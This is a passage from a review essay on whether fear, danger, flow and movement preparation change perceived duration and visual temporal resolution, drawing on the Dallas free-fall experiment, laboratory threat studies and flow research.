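In Popular Science's *When Life Flashes Before Your Eyes*, a reporter who later took the same drop writes that he felt time "begin to crawl" and forced himself to look at the display, but the numbers stayed too blurry to read. He was only one person, and he knew that Eagleman, who ran the experiment, expected the fall to feel long. Still, his account suggests that someone can feel time slow without any visible gain in resolution.

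Arstila also objects that the effect is too small. Survivors describe a few seconds that seemed like five minutes, and he doubts that a 36% difference comes from the same experience. If the drop did not produce the experience that survivors describe, it can't show what their vision was like. But it does rule out anything resembling a slow-motion film for the people who took part. If their vision had merely doubled in speed, their thresholds would have fallen to about 24 milliseconds by day and 17 at night, and they would have read the display easily.

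The 36% figure depends on a questionable comparison. Stetson and colleagues' summary describes it as the difference between people's own falls and other people's, but the earlier judgement was of an imagined fall of their own. That imagined fall might have come out too short for either of two reasons. Arstila cites research in which people underestimated how long a task would take before they did it. In another experiment, people who imagined the second hand of a clock moving for 15 or 30 seconds gave shorter durations when they pictured the clock farther away, and the participants in Dallas had watched the other person's fall from a distance.

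The real fall lasted 2.49 seconds. Participants underestimated the imagined fall by 13%, at 2.17 seconds, and overestimated the remembered fall by 19%. About two-fifths of the difference between the two judgements therefore comes from underestimating the imagined fall, which has nothing to do with fear. Participants always made the judgements in the same order, and nobody made both without falling in between, so practice with the stopwatch could also have contributed.

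If 19% is the better estimate of how much longer the fall seemed, the vision test could have missed a speed-up of the same size. A 19% speed-up would lower the average threshold to about 40 milliseconds by day, only slightly below the display's 41.4. At night the threshold would be about 28 milliseconds, still too long to read a display at 27.4.

The published numbers are safer to use than later figures from Eagleman, which might have strengthened the case but do not agree with them. Popular Science reports that 23 people took the drop in the first round and that their average estimate was closer to 4 seconds than to the true 2.6. The published average was 2.96. The magazine also describes a 150-foot drop, but 150 feet is the height of the platform, and a fall of that length would take about three seconds rather than 2.6.

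An independent repetition with more people would settle several of these doubts. *The mind's clock in sport* (Sysoeva, Bolshakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 experimental studies of timing in athletes and people doing extreme sports, but includes no such repetition. Only two of the 32 studies measured temporal resolution. The review covers work published between 2005 and 2025, but it draws on only two databases, so it may have missed relevant studies.

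Buckley instead studies sports in which a mistake can kill, such as kayaking over waterfalls and surfing large waves above shallow reefs. He draws on more than 30,000 participant-hours of observation and on his own analyses of 60 narrow escapes. The danger is more real than in the drop, but skilled kayakers choose their waterfalls, so surprise is often missing here too. Observation also can't measure how finely anyone sees. An experiment with a sudden and real threat to life would be unethical, so every study lacks something found in the accident reports.

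### Is sharper vision the right thing to look for?

Time might seem to slow during a fall without any change in vision. Stetson and colleagues assume that if time seemed to slow, people's temporal resolution would become finer. Phillips (2013) rejects this assumption in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*. He thinks that people perceive how long an event lasts partly by comparing it with the thoughts, memories and images that pass through their minds during it. If more of these than usual pass during a one-second fall, the fall will seem long, however well the person sees flicker.

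In a related argument, Arstila cites the vision researcher Alex Holcombe's distinction between fast limits of about 50 milliseconds, which come from early stages of vision, and slow limits of about 200 milliseconds, which come from later stages such as recognising words. The flicker limit is one of the fast ones. Survivors describe slowed time as affecting everything they perceive at once, so Arstila sees no reason why it should change an early stage of vision.

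Arstila also argues that sharper vision alone would have the opposite effect. If the eyes delivered more snapshots per second while the rest of the mind worked at its usual pace, a person would have more to take in than they could handle, and the world would seem to rush past, as it does in an action film with very quick cuts. He grants that the world could seem slow if the whole brain sped up, vision and thought together, but then the faster thinking alone would explain the slowness.

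The test is still useful, because "time slowed down" might mean, among other things, that the whole brain speeds up. Someone whose whole brain ran 36% faster should have been able to read most of the digits, so the result counts against the idea that danger speeds up the whole brain by that much, at least in a fall of this kind.

Peter Tse, a neuroscientist at Dartmouth College, raised a different objection in Popular Science. He thinks the retina cannot process images fast enough for the test to work under any circumstances, in which case failing to read the digits would not be evidence about the brain. Eagleman replied that the retina processes images about 100 times a second. This seems to answer the objection, since the display completed only about 24 cycles a second by day and 36 at night. Stetson and colleagues, who place the limit in the brain, add that neurons in the temporal cortex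 of primates can follow complex images at 72 a second, and that many medicines change the flicker fusion threshold.

Tse argues that the fall feels long because the brain processes more information per second when people pay close attention. Someone who takes in as much during a shorter fall as they normally would in four seconds concludes that it lasted four seconds. Eagleman objects that such people should also have seen the digits flicker more slowly. That follows only if the extra information comes from more snapshots per second. If people take in more from each snapshot, their temporal resolution could stay the same.

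### What they measured and what they conjectured

Stetson and colleagues measured judged duration and visual temporal resolution. People gave longer estimates after the fall, but their resolution did not increase to match. They conclude that subjective time does not speed up or slow down as a single whole. This agrees with evidence that judged duration and the felt passage of time can differ.

They go further in their summary, writing that the findings suggest time-slowing is "a function of recollection, not perception". At the end of the paper they are more cautious, and speculate that the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotional memory, may lay down a richer record of a frightening event. This would make the event seem longer in retrospect, as the memory-density account describes. But they tested people's memory only for the length of the fall and the digits, so they could not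 check whether people with richer memories gave longer estimates.

Ruling out sharper vision also doesn't establish that memory is responsible. The stopwatch task is a reproduction task, like those in the internal clock model. If a participant's internal clock ran 19% fast during the fall and returned to normal before they picked up the stopwatch, they would reproduce 2.49 seconds as 2.96, which is the average. Faster thought could lengthen the estimate too. Memory, a faster clock and faster thought all fit both results.

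Popular Science states without qualification that the fall does not seem to take longer while people are falling, and that they only remember it that way. The experiment cannot show this, because nobody asked the participants about the length of the fall while they were in the air. The claim also fits poorly with the reporter's own description of time crawling on the way down, although he too wrote it afterwards.

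### Timing before the danger is over

When people judge time while they are still in a frightening place, their answers are harder to explain by what they remember afterwards. In an experiment published by Langer and colleagues in 1961 and summarised by Phillips, people indicated when they thought five seconds had passed while moving towards a precipice or away from it. On average, those moving towards it did so after 3.37 seconds, and those moving away after 4.22 seconds.

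In terms of the internal clock model, the clock ran about 25% faster on the way towards the edge than on the way back. This is about the size of the effect in Dallas, but here the event was not yet over, so a richer memory of it could not explain the difference. Fear is not the only possible explanation, though. People approaching an edge may also want the five seconds to be over and so say sooner that they are.

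Sysoeva and colleagues describe a study in which Castellà and colleagues gave a similar task to climbers on a high rope bridge. The climbers pressed a button when they thought a minute had passed, once in the middle of the bridge and again later in a safe place. They pressed too early both times, but the error was smaller in the safe place. The climbers who felt more aroused pressed earlier and afterward gave longer estimates of how long the crossing had taken. A faster clock should produce both effects.

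Yet the more aroused climbers also said that time had passed faster. Their estimates of how long the crossing took therefore suggest that arousal stretches time, while their reports of how quickly time passed suggest the reverse. Climbers who felt less in control also gave longer estimates, but this link disappeared once the researchers allowed for how long each crossing had really taken. They may have given longer estimates because their crossings took longer.

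### Fear and excitement in skydivers

Excitement can arouse people as much as fear does, but a 2007 study by Campbell and Bryant linked the two to opposite errors in judging time. Novice skydivers estimated afterwards how long their jump had taken. According to Sysoeva and colleagues, those who had felt more fear before and during the jump gave longer estimates, while those who had felt more excitement gave shorter ones.

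The skydivers' interval was much longer than any accident. Sysoeva and colleagues put it at about 35 minutes. Their figures are not always reliable, since they give the 2.49-second fall in Dallas as about two minutes, but Arstila also puts the interval at around half an hour. A parachute descent takes only a few minutes, so most of that time was presumably preparation and the flight up. The study is therefore at least as much about dread and anticipation as about falling.

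Arousal alone cannot explain the difference over that length of time. In the internal clock model, arousal speeds up the pacemaker, so fear and excitement should both have lengthened the estimates. Attention might explain it, if frightened people kept thinking about when the jump would come while excited people were absorbed in the experience. But Campbell and Bryant did not assign people to be afraid or excited, so some other difference between the two groups of novices could have caused the result.

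Whether arousal is pleasant or unpleasant may matter for thinking as well as for timing. In 2019 Castellà, Boned and colleagues published a study of memory, attention and decision-making in skydivers. According to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology website, they could not rule out that people in earlier studies, where stress had made thinking worse, had found the stress unpleasant, and they argue that anxiety and arousal should not be treated as the same thing. If they are right, a fall that terrifies one person and thrills another could affect the two differently, and averaging their results would hide the difference.

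Researchers can use virtual reality to frighten people without a real fall. Fairclough, Baker and Odgen had 44 people move through a virtual environment, about 14 metres by 8, in which they seemed to be 200 metres up and were likely to have a virtual fall. Time seemed to pass more slowly for those with higher skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal.

The climbers on the rope bridge reported the opposite. Their arousal was measured by their own ratings, and such ratings do not always match the body's responses, which the virtual reality study measured by skin conductance. The climbers were also at a real height, while the people in virtual reality were not. Neither difference obviously explains why time should seem to speed up in one case and slow down in the other.

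## Laboratory studies of fear, threat and surprise

Laboratory researchers can measure reactions to threat far more often than Stetson and colleagues could, because most people will look at several hundred unpleasant pictures in an hour, while few will drop from a tower more than once for an experiment. Laboratory studies also let researchers change one thing at a time, but the threats have to be mild, such as photographs of war, electric shocks to the wrist, a circle that grows on a screen or a virtual drop.

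### Frightening pictures and approaching objects

Many of these experiments use a bisection task. People learn a short standard duration and a long one, then sort other durations by which standard they more closely resemble. The bisection point is the duration that a person calls long half the time. If frightening pictures seem to last longer, people start calling them long at shorter durations, so the bisection point falls.

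In one experiment in *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* (2012), 16 people judged how long pictures lasted. The pictures varied in pleasantness and arousal. Among the highly arousing pictures, the bisection point (the duration judged "short" as often as "long") was 905 milliseconds for unpleasant ones and 961 for pleasant ones, so the unpleasant pictures seemed to last about 6% longer. Among the calmer pictures, pleasant ones seemed to last longer than neutral pictures of spiders.

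Other studies differ on which emotions make time seem longer. *Emotional pictures and time* (Bratzke, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, pictures shown for 0.8 or 3.5 seconds seemed longer the more arousing they were, whether or not they were pleasant. In another, sounds lasting 2 to 6 seconds seemed shorter the more arousing they were. A 2023 meta-analysis by Cui and colleagues found large inconsistencies, though on average unpleasant things seemed longer than pleasant ones and higher arousal made things seem longer.

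Cui and colleagues also found that emotion affects estimates in seconds more than it affects reproductions. The internal clock model predicts this if the clock is still running fast when people reproduce the interval.

Bratzke then ran a larger experiment than most he reviews. He had 87 people view pictures on their own computers for 2, 4 or 6 seconds and mark each duration on a scale from 0 to 10 seconds. The estimates averaged 3.60 seconds for arousing pictures and 3.59 for calm ones. Bratzke had left out the most extreme images for ethical reasons, and his participants found the arousing pictures less arousing than earlier viewers had. The result is good evidence that mildly arousing pictures don't lengthen perceived time much, but it doesn't show what stronger ones would do.

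An object on a collision course is a more direct threat than a photograph. In *Distortions of Subjective Time Perception Within and Across Senses*, van Wassenhove, Buonomano and colleagues (2008) showed people a series of images, most lasting half a second, and asked whether the fourth lasted longer or shorter than the others. In some trials the fourth image grew, to imitate an approaching object, and in others it shrank. People judged the growing image to last longer.

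Wittmann (2017), in *Why Time Slows Down during an Accident*, describes how he and van Wassenhove repeated the test with 15 students in a brain scanner. The students answered "longer" more often for a growing circle than for a steady or shrinking one, an effect that Wittmann calls "small but clear". Change in size alone cannot explain this, since the shrinking circle changed size too. The cingulate cortex, a region that is often active when people think about themselves, was also more active when the circle grew. Wittmann suggests that the students took the circle as a threat to them personally. He partly acknowledges that this is a guess. The region has several functions, so its activity can't show that anyone felt threatened.

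### A faster clock or captured attention

In the internal clock model, emotion could change judged duration by speeding up the pacemaker or by drawing attention towards or away from time. The errors these changes produce vary differently with the length of the interval. The table shows the error for three hypothetical changes.

| What changes | 1-second interval | 2-second interval | 4-second interval |
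|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker runs 10% fast | 0.1 s too long | 0.2 s too long | 0.4 s too long |
| Switch closes 0.1 s late | 0.1 s too short | 0.1 s too short | 0.1 s too short |
| Switch lets through 10% fewer pulses than usual | 0.1 s too short | 0.2 s too short | 0.4 s too short |

A frightening picture could lengthen a time estimate by speeding up the pacemaker or by holding the viewer's attention. To separate the two, Lui, Penney and Schirmer (2011), in *Emotion Effects on Timing*, asked people to time a neutral stimulus just after an emotional picture. The neutral stimulus should seem longer if the pacemaker was still running fast, and shorter if attention was still on the picture.

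In Lui and colleagues' first experiment, 14 women saw a circle for 1.2 seconds, then a picture for 0.8 seconds, and half a second later a second circle that lasted slightly more or less than 1.2 seconds. They were more likely to judge the second circle shorter when the picture showed something like an assault or a mutilated body than when it showed a plant or a building. The researchers found the same effect with pleasant pictures such as fireworks, and with tones instead of circles.

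They also repeated the experiment with a two-second gap after the picture, which is the best test of the pacemaker. According to Lui and colleagues, the body's arousal peaks three to six seconds after an emotional picture appears. In the original version, the later circle had disappeared before then. With the longer gap, it was visible from about three to four seconds after the picture appeared. A fast pacemaker should have had a clear effect at that point, but people still judged the circle shorter.

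Only the last experiment varied the interval widely enough to show how the error changes with duration. Each of 14 women saw a picture, watched a circle for 1.1, 1.7 or 2.3 seconds, and then reproduced its duration. After a disturbing picture, the reproductions were shorter by 56, 61 and 91 milliseconds respectively. If the switch had only closed late, the loss would have stayed near 56 milliseconds. If the switch had let through a constant proportion fewer pulses, the loss would have grown to about 87 and then 117 milliseconds. The results lie between these two patterns, and the statistical test did not detect any growth. Lui and colleagues think both mechanisms may contribute, which is consistent with the results but not confirmed by them.

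These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that emotion affects timing only by speeding up a pacemaker. But they don't show that danger should make a crash seem short, because a driver in a skid is timing the threat itself rather than a neutral event that follows it.

### Fear and anxiety

Sarigiannidis, Grillon and colleagues (2020), in *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*, distinguish fear of an immediate and certain threat from anxiety about one that may come at any time. They predicted that fear would make time seem longer by focusing attention on the present, while anxiety would make time seem shorter by drawing attention to what might happen next.

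To produce anxiety, the researchers told participants that they might receive a painful shock to the wrist at any moment while a border of one colour was on the screen. When the border was another colour, participants were safe. In both conditions they did a bisection task with pictures of faces. To produce fear, the researchers used blue and green patterns, one of which always ended in a shock and the other never. In the table, *d* is the difference between the threatening and safe conditions in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

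| People | Durations | Threat | How the pictures seemed | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3–0.7 s | Shock at any time | 6% shorter | 0.76 |
| 25 | 1.4–2.6 s | Shock at any time | 4% shorter | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1.4–2.6 s | Warned of shocks, but none came | 5% shorter | 0.60 |
| 25 | 1.4–2.6 s | Certain shock at the end | 4% longer, not significant | 0.40 |
| 35 | 1.4–2.6 s | Certain, stronger shock at the end | 1% longer, not significant | 0.06 |

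According to the title, anxiety makes time "pass quicker", but participants judged only how long the pictures lasted. There is good evidence that anxiety made the pictures seem shorter, because the effect appeared three times and the combined effect was 0.68. It appeared even when no shocks came, so pain cannot be the cause. Anxiety should have sped up the pacemaker and made the pictures seem longer, so Sarigiannidis and colleagues attribute the shortening to distraction.

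The size of the shift fits a steady loss of pulses better than a late start in timing. The bisection point moved by 27 milliseconds for pictures of around half a second and about 90 for pictures of around two seconds, so the error grew nearly in proportion to the interval. However, this comparison is between different groups of people.

In the experiment that showed pictures for the shortest time, the effect faded in the last third of the session, although participants still said they were as anxious as before. They may have learned to do the task in spite of the threat.

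The evidence on fear is less clear. In 2015, Fayolle and colleagues found that a shock greatly lengthened judged duration, with a *d* of 1.89 for intervals of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. But their shocks arrived while people were still timing the stimulus, so pain or recovery from it may have produced the effect. Sarigiannidis and colleagues moved the shock to the end and found at most a small lengthening. When they used more people and stronger shocks, the effect shrank, which suggests that the earlier hint of lengthening was due to chance.

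Sarigiannidis and colleagues' fear experiments may not have frightened participants, though. Participants knew exactly when each shock would come, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have got used to the shocks. They asked how unpleasant the shocks were, but not how afraid people felt while waiting.

If distraction explains the shorter times, anxiety should make time seem longer to people who keep thinking about when an ordeal will begin, as Campbell and Bryant's frightened skydivers may have done.

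### A walk on virtual ice

Virtual reality can produce a more convincing danger than a shock to the wrist. In Fairclough, Baker and colleagues' *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat* (2024), participants walked on a virtual grid of ice blocks high in the air. Some blocks cracked but held, and others shattered and dropped anyone who stood on them with both feet. Participants could test a block with one foot first, but most blocks in the middle of the course cracked or gave way, so falls were hard to avoid.

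Afterwards, participants rated how time had passed from 1 (very slowly) to 10 (very quickly), with 5 as normal. The average was 6.7, so time seemed to have passed faster than usual. Participants also estimated on average that the crossing had lasted 266 seconds, when it had taken 175. For the group as a whole, the threat therefore seemed both fast and long, as Wearden's action film did to its viewers.

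People in the group whose skin conductance rose one standard deviation more than average rated time as passing about 0.4 standard deviations more slowly, with the number of falls, heart rate and other factors held equal. Skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, had almost no relation to people's estimates, in seconds, of how long the walk had lasted (a standardised coefficient of 0.03).

Fairclough and colleagues based this finding on only 37 people, after excluding outliers, and used a model with five predictors. Participants also chose their own pace and strategy, so the slower time may have come from how they approached the task rather than from the arousal itself.

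Falls had an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. People who had more falls said that time had passed faster and tended to give shorter estimates. Fairclough and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that falling distracted people from the passage of time. If the falls were the most frightening part of the walk, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear slows time.

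Bratzke's participants also rated how fast time seemed to pass, with higher numbers meaning faster. Their ratings averaged 5.3 out of 10 for arousing pictures and 5.0 for calm ones. Higher ratings of their own arousal went with time seeming to pass faster, as they did among the climbers on the rope bridge.

The content of the pictures may explain the contrast with the virtual world. Seven of Bratzke's 12 arousing pictures contained people or animals, compared with two of the 12 calm ones, and he notes that scenes suggesting more activity may make time seem to pass faster.

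### Does emotion sharpen temporal resolution?

Kobayashi and Ichikawa (2023), in *Emotional response evoked by viewing facial expression pictures*, argue that vision was difficult to measure accurately in the Dallas experiment because there was only a single short fall and the display moved with the arm. They and others have studied how emotion affects vision using a fixed screen, usually with photographs of faces.

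In Bocanegra and Zeelenberg's *Emotion-induced trade-offs in spatiotemporal vision* (2011), people saw a frightened or neutral face and then a ring. In half the trials, the ring disappeared for 10 to 30 milliseconds and came back. According to Kobayashi and Ichikawa, people noticed 92.1% of these interruptions after a frightened face and 88.4% after a neutral one. But the frightened face made them worse at seeing a small gap in the ring. Bocanegra and Zeelenberg attribute this to a trade-off between fast, coarse visual channels and slow, detailed ones. If so, fear shifted the balance between them and did not speed up vision as a whole.

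In another paper from the same year, *Emotional cues enhance the attentional effects on spatial and temporal resolution*, the same two researchers found the reverse. Frightened faces that drew attention to a place on the screen made people better at seeing fine detail there and worse at seeing rapid flicker.

Kobayashi and Ichikawa instead measured a threshold, how long a change in a picture had to last for each person to notice it half the time. They showed 19 students a colour photograph of a face for one second, then in most trials switched it to a paler version for 10 to 50 milliseconds. The threshold, taken as the middle of the average confidence interval, was 30.6 milliseconds for neutral faces and about 29 for angry, frightened and joyful ones, so emotion shortened it by about 1.5 milliseconds, or 5%. In a later experiment, angry faces shortened the threshold by a similar amount, and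 faces that people rated as more arousing had shorter thresholds.

This small difference is weak evidence for faster vision. In the same experiments, emotion had no detectable effect on how well people could tell trials with a pale face from trials without one. Greater sensitivity to colour might also help people notice a brief change of colour without making them any better at separating two events in time.

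To test whether emotion was responsible, Kobayashi and Ichikawa turned the faces upside down, which makes expressions harder to read. The effect was no longer statistically significant, but the middle of the interval was still about 1.3 milliseconds shorter for angry faces than for neutral ones, compared with 1.5 milliseconds with upright faces. Something in the photographs other than the emotion may therefore explain part of the gain for anger.

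Other attempts to find sharper vision have failed. Kobayashi and Ichikawa reported in 2016 that people noticed brief changes more easily in frightening pictures. But when Nomura and Yotsumoto repeated the test in 2018, detection was better in safe-looking pictures, according to FORRT's *Emotions Evoked by Viewing Pictures may Affect Temporal Aspects of Visual Processing*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. In Kobayashi and Ichikawa's *Effects of Emotional Facial Expression on the Temporal Resolution of Visual Processing* (2019), temporal resolution fell after a frightened face when the target appeared where the face had been.

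Even if the 5% gain is real, it doesn't conflict with the free-fall result, because the display in Dallas could not have detected a gain that small. A 5% gain wouldn't make the world look like a slow-motion film either. Kobayashi and Ichikawa also cite evidence that emotion's effect on temporal resolution does not correlate with its effect on perceived duration.

People may still feel that they see more finely. *Appetizing Imagery Puts Visual Perception on Fast Forward*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which viewers watched images fade and judged how smooth the fade was. They reported finer changes over time in negative images and coarser ones in positive images. The experiment recorded how the images looked to viewers, not what they could detect. A survivor who remembers seeing every detail of a crash may be describing a similar impression.

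### Surprise and the effort of coding

Noyes and Kletti thought surprise was important in accidents, and surprise can change judged duration without any threat. When one picture appears several times in a row and then a different one appears, the different one seems to last longer, although all stay on the screen for the same time. Tse and colleagues reported this "oddball effect" in 2004, and Sarigiannidis and colleagues attribute it to the extra attention that a surprising item attracts.

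*The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration* (Pariyadath and Eagleman, 2007) tested whether time as a whole slows down during the odd item. If it did, a tone playing at the same moment should sound lower, as it does on a slowed-down tape, and a flickering light should seem to flicker more slowly. If the odd item seemed 10% longer for this reason, a 440-hertz tone would sound like one of 400 hertz, a drop of more than a semitone and a half that most listeners would notice.

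People judged the unexpected picture to last longer, but neither the pitch of the sound nor the rate of the flicker seemed to change. Pariyadath and Eagleman conclude that subjective time as a whole did not slow. Like the free-fall experiment, theirs suggests that an event can seem longer without any change in how finely people perceive it.

Eagleman and Pariyadath later proposed that judged duration reflects how much neural activity the brain uses to represent a stimulus. Neurons tend to respond less each time the same picture appears, so a repeated picture would seem short, and an odd one, which gets a full response, would seem long by comparison. On this view, part of the oddball effect may come from repeated pictures seeming shorter than they are, without the odd one seeming longer than it is.

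Research on other stimuli fits the proposal. *The Self-Simulational Theory of temporal extension* (Bellingrath, 2023) reports that larger, more intense and more complex stimuli seem to last longer, while repeated and expected ones seem shorter. A growing circle might also take more effort to code than a steady one, which would make it seem to last longer even without fear. Bratzke's results fit less well, because pictures of war and explosions probably take more effort to code than pictures of grass, yet people judged that both lasted equally long.

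"Effort" is also hard to measure independently. Without such a measure, anyone could explain a stimulus that seemed long by saying that it took more effort. *Trial-by-trial predictions of subjective time from human brain activity* (2022) describes a way around this problem, a model that estimates duration from changes in activity across the brain's perceptual areas, without a separate clock. Tests against brain scans supported the model. It doesn't measure effort itself, but it links judged duration to perceptual processing in a way that researchers can check.

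The coding-effort proposal would explain why a crash seems long by the unfamiliarity of almost everything in it. Temporal resolution would stay the same, as it did in the Dallas free-fall experiment. Unlike the memory-density account, the proposal would attribute the longer duration to extra neural activity during the event, whether or not the person remembers it later.

### What mild threats can show about accidents

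Most laboratory experiments use intervals between a third of a second and six seconds, which is the right range for studying accidents, since many last only a few seconds. Experiments are also good for testing general claims, such as the claim that fear or arousal always lengthens judged duration. If that were true, mild threats should lengthen it too, perhaps by less. But anxious people judged pictures to be shorter in duration, so the claim is false.

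Claims about extreme danger are harder to test in the laboratory. Wittmann, who once felt time slow down while his own car was skidding, writes that his experiments "could not provoke a real slow-motion effect". Fairclough and colleagues doubt whether a visual illusion of height can produce a realistic response when people know that they cannot be hurt. Laboratory effects of a few per cent can't show whether the same effect becomes much larger in a crash or whether the experience in a crash has a different cause.

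A crash happens once and without warning, but researchers need many trials to detect a difference of a few milliseconds, and repetition removes surprise. Kobayashi and Ichikawa's students looked at the same 16 photographs over 560 trials, and the growing image in van Wassenhove and colleagues' experiment always came fourth.

The available answers also limited how large an effect people could report. In a bisection task, they can call a picture only short or long. Bratzke's scale stopped at 10 seconds, so nobody could report that a 2-second picture had seemed more than five times its real length. None of these experiments measured how quickly frightened people were thinking, so they don't test the faster-thought account.

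## Flow, sport and readiness to act

People also say that time changes during flow, a state of full absorption in a demanding task. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who developed the idea, wrote that "hours can pass in minutes and minutes can look like hours". Sinnett, Jäger and colleagues (2020) write in *Flow States and Associated Changes in Spatial and Temporal Processing* that flow requires a challenge that matches the person's skill, clear goals and immediate feedback. They say that people in flow concentrate entirely on the task, stop worrying about what others think, feel in control and often lose their normal sense of time.

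### Why flow is not simply another case of slowing

Most people say that time passed quickly during flow. In *Simplicity and predictability*, an interview study of office workers, an accounts clerk described checking pages of figures for what seemed like 30 minutes and finding that almost an hour had gone. This is like Wearden's stories of "fast time", in which people infer from the clock that time went quickly.

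Peter Hancock and colleagues pooled 1,094 results from 63 articles in *A meta-analysis of flow effects and the perception of time* (2019). A changed sense of time correlated at 0.40 with the emotional side of flow, 0.21 with changes in consciousness and 0.17 with performance. The strongest link accounts for about 16% of the variation between people and the weakest for about 3%. Flow questionnaires often include items about time, such as "I lost track of time", so part of each correlation may come from counting the same answer twice. These correlations also can't show whether time seemed to speed up or slow down.

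Experiments give a clearer answer about direction. *Time flies when you're having flow* (Lemmens, Clark and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier ones. Keller and Bless (2008) had people play Tetris at a speed that was too slow, too fast or adapted to the player. Players felt the most flow in the adaptive version and felt that time had passed faster. In a virtual reality game that Rutrecht and colleagues studied in 2021, players who felt more flow also said that time had gone faster, but their estimates of the session's duration did not vary with flow, averaging 24 minutes for a 25-minute session.

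Lemmens and colleagues had seventy students play Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which players strike approaching blocks to music, for three sessions of 8 minutes and 28 seconds each. About 13 blocks a minute arrived in the easy session, 147 in the medium one and 379 in the hard one. The students called out whenever they thought another 50 seconds had passed, and after each session they estimated its length.

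| Session | Flow score, out of 5 | Heart rate per minute | When students called "50 seconds" | Later estimate of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.22 | 101 | 49.8 s | 9.3 min |
| Medium | 3.85 | 105 | 44.8 s | 8.9 min |
| Hard | 3.45 | 111 | 48.3 s | 8.6 min |

The later estimates did not differ reliably between sessions, but the students called out earliest in the medium session, where they felt the most flow. Lemmens and colleagues take this as evidence that time flew. Early calls are usually read the opposite way, because someone who calls 50 seconds after 44.8 has overestimated the elapsed time by about 12%. Players who had lost track of time should have called late. The climbers on the rope bridge also overestimated the time. Arousal doesn't explain the early calls, since heart rate was highest in the hard session.

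Lemmens and colleagues may have excluded some late calls when they cleaned their data. They discarded every interval longer than 75 seconds because students sometimes missed a call. But a deeply absorbed student might well have let 80 seconds go by, and the analysis would have left out the cases that best fit the idea that time flies.

### Athletes who describe slow motion

Some athletes, like the ice hockey player in Taylor's collection, report that time slows down. Sinnett and colleagues quote a javelin thrower who said of a throw that "it was like things were in slow motion".

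Taylor suggests that time speeds up in ordinary flow but slows down when absorption is much deeper. A good test would follow the same people through several depths of absorption and look for the point at which time stops speeding up, because in a simple correlation between flow and time the two effects would partly cancel out. Lemmens and colleagues varied difficulty in this way, but flow averaged under 4 out of 5 even in their best session, which is probably far short of what Taylor has in mind.

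*Flowing between gongs*, a study of musicians who play together, comes closer. The more active and interactive kinds of shared flow went with a feeling that time was flying, while the more absorbed kinds did not. This fits the first half of Taylor's suggestion, that the speeding-up fades as absorption deepens, but it doesn't show that time then slows. In another study of musicians, *Inducing and disrupting flow during music performance*, flow and distorted time had a correlation of −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. With 20 pairs of scores, though, a correlation had to be about 0.44 or stronger to be statistically significant, and all the links in the meta-analysis were weaker than that.

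Intense flow may also make time seem neither faster nor slower. *How physical activity and passion color the passage of time*, a study of ultra-trail runners, notes that people in intense flow sometimes describe this timelessness, much as people do in near-death reports. A study that uses a scale from "very slowly" to "very fast" could mistake timelessness for ordinary time, because the scale has no option for it.

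Reports of slow motion in sport also raise the possibility that athletes see better when they play well. Sinnett and colleagues cite research in which better baseball and tennis players rated the ball as moving more slowly. But such comparisons may only show that good players differ from weak ones. The result could also come from memory, if people who played badly remember the task as harder than it looked at the time.

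To avoid these problems, Sinnett and colleagues compared each person's results on a computer task before and after three ordinary practice sessions. The participants were 11 athletes and 16 musicians. Two lines appeared on a screen, one slightly after the other, and participants said which had come first. The time between the lines shrank after three correct answers and grew after a mistake. Sinnett and colleagues used the answers to calculate the shortest gap at which each person could reliably judge the order, typically about 50 milliseconds.

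This threshold improved by 5.8 milliseconds more between the two tests for each extra point of flow on a five-point scale. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.055), and flow scores did little to help predict the thresholds. Flow had a clearer effect on attention. A cue on one side of the screen normally makes a line on that side seem to come first, and each extra point of flow reduced this bias by 21 milliseconds. The participants may therefore have concentrated better after a session with more flow, without seeing any faster.

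The test also came after practice, when the flow may already have ended. Sinnett and colleagues chose this timing because a test during flow would almost surely interrupt it, which makes it difficult to measure how well an athlete sees during a great performance.

### Getting ready to move

A brief reaching movement is much easier to study than flow. Ball players have reported that the ball slows down just before they hit it, so Hagura, Kanai and colleagues (2012) asked in *Ready steady slow* whether preparing a movement changes how people see. Participants held down a key in front of a screen, and a sign on a white disc told them whether to reach or stay still. When the disc became hollow, they either touched the screen as quickly as they could or kept pressing the key. They then said whether the disc had lasted a short or a long time compared with those in earlier trials.

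Hagura and colleagues ran this experiment and four variations on it, with 56 people in all.

| People | Task while waiting | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Judge how long the disc lasted, before reaching or staying still | The disc seemed 85 ms longer before a reach |
| 9 | Judge the disc before identifying a letter, without reaching | No reliable change; if anything, 72 ms shorter |
| 12 | Judge a disc that did or did not show where to reach | The disc seemed 68 ms longer when people knew the direction |
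| 12 | Judge whether a patch flickered slowly or fast | Flicker seemed 0.14 hertz slower before a reach |
| 11 | Look for a C or a G in a rapid series of letters | 7.2 percentage points more correct answers in the last 300 ms before a reach |

The discs lasted about 1.15 seconds on average, so a lengthening of 85 milliseconds is about 7%. People who were waiting to identify a letter showed no such effect, so getting ready for a demanding task was not enough to produce it. The effect was stronger when people could plan a specific reach. Hagura and colleagues argue that this counts against arousal as the cause, because waiting for a target in an unknown place should be more arousing than waiting for one in a known place.

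The flicker seemed slower, which suggests that more than the estimate of duration changed, unlike in the oddball experiments. Attention doesn't explain this, because paying attention to a flickering light usually makes it seem faster. But the change was small. If the whole scene had slowed by the same 7% as the disc, flicker of about 7.7 hertz should have seemed roughly half a hertz slower, over three times the change that Hagura and colleagues found. They acknowledge the difference and point out that judgements of duration and flicker rate don't always change together.

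The letter task is the best evidence for a real gain in visual processing. Participants watched series of 24 letters, shown at about 21 a second, and reported whether each series contained a C or a G. This question has a correct answer, unlike a question about how long something seemed. The letters also went by too quickly for a second look, so a richer memory formed afterwards couldn't supply a letter that people had missed. People who were about to reach did better towards the end of the series, while those who were staying still did worse.

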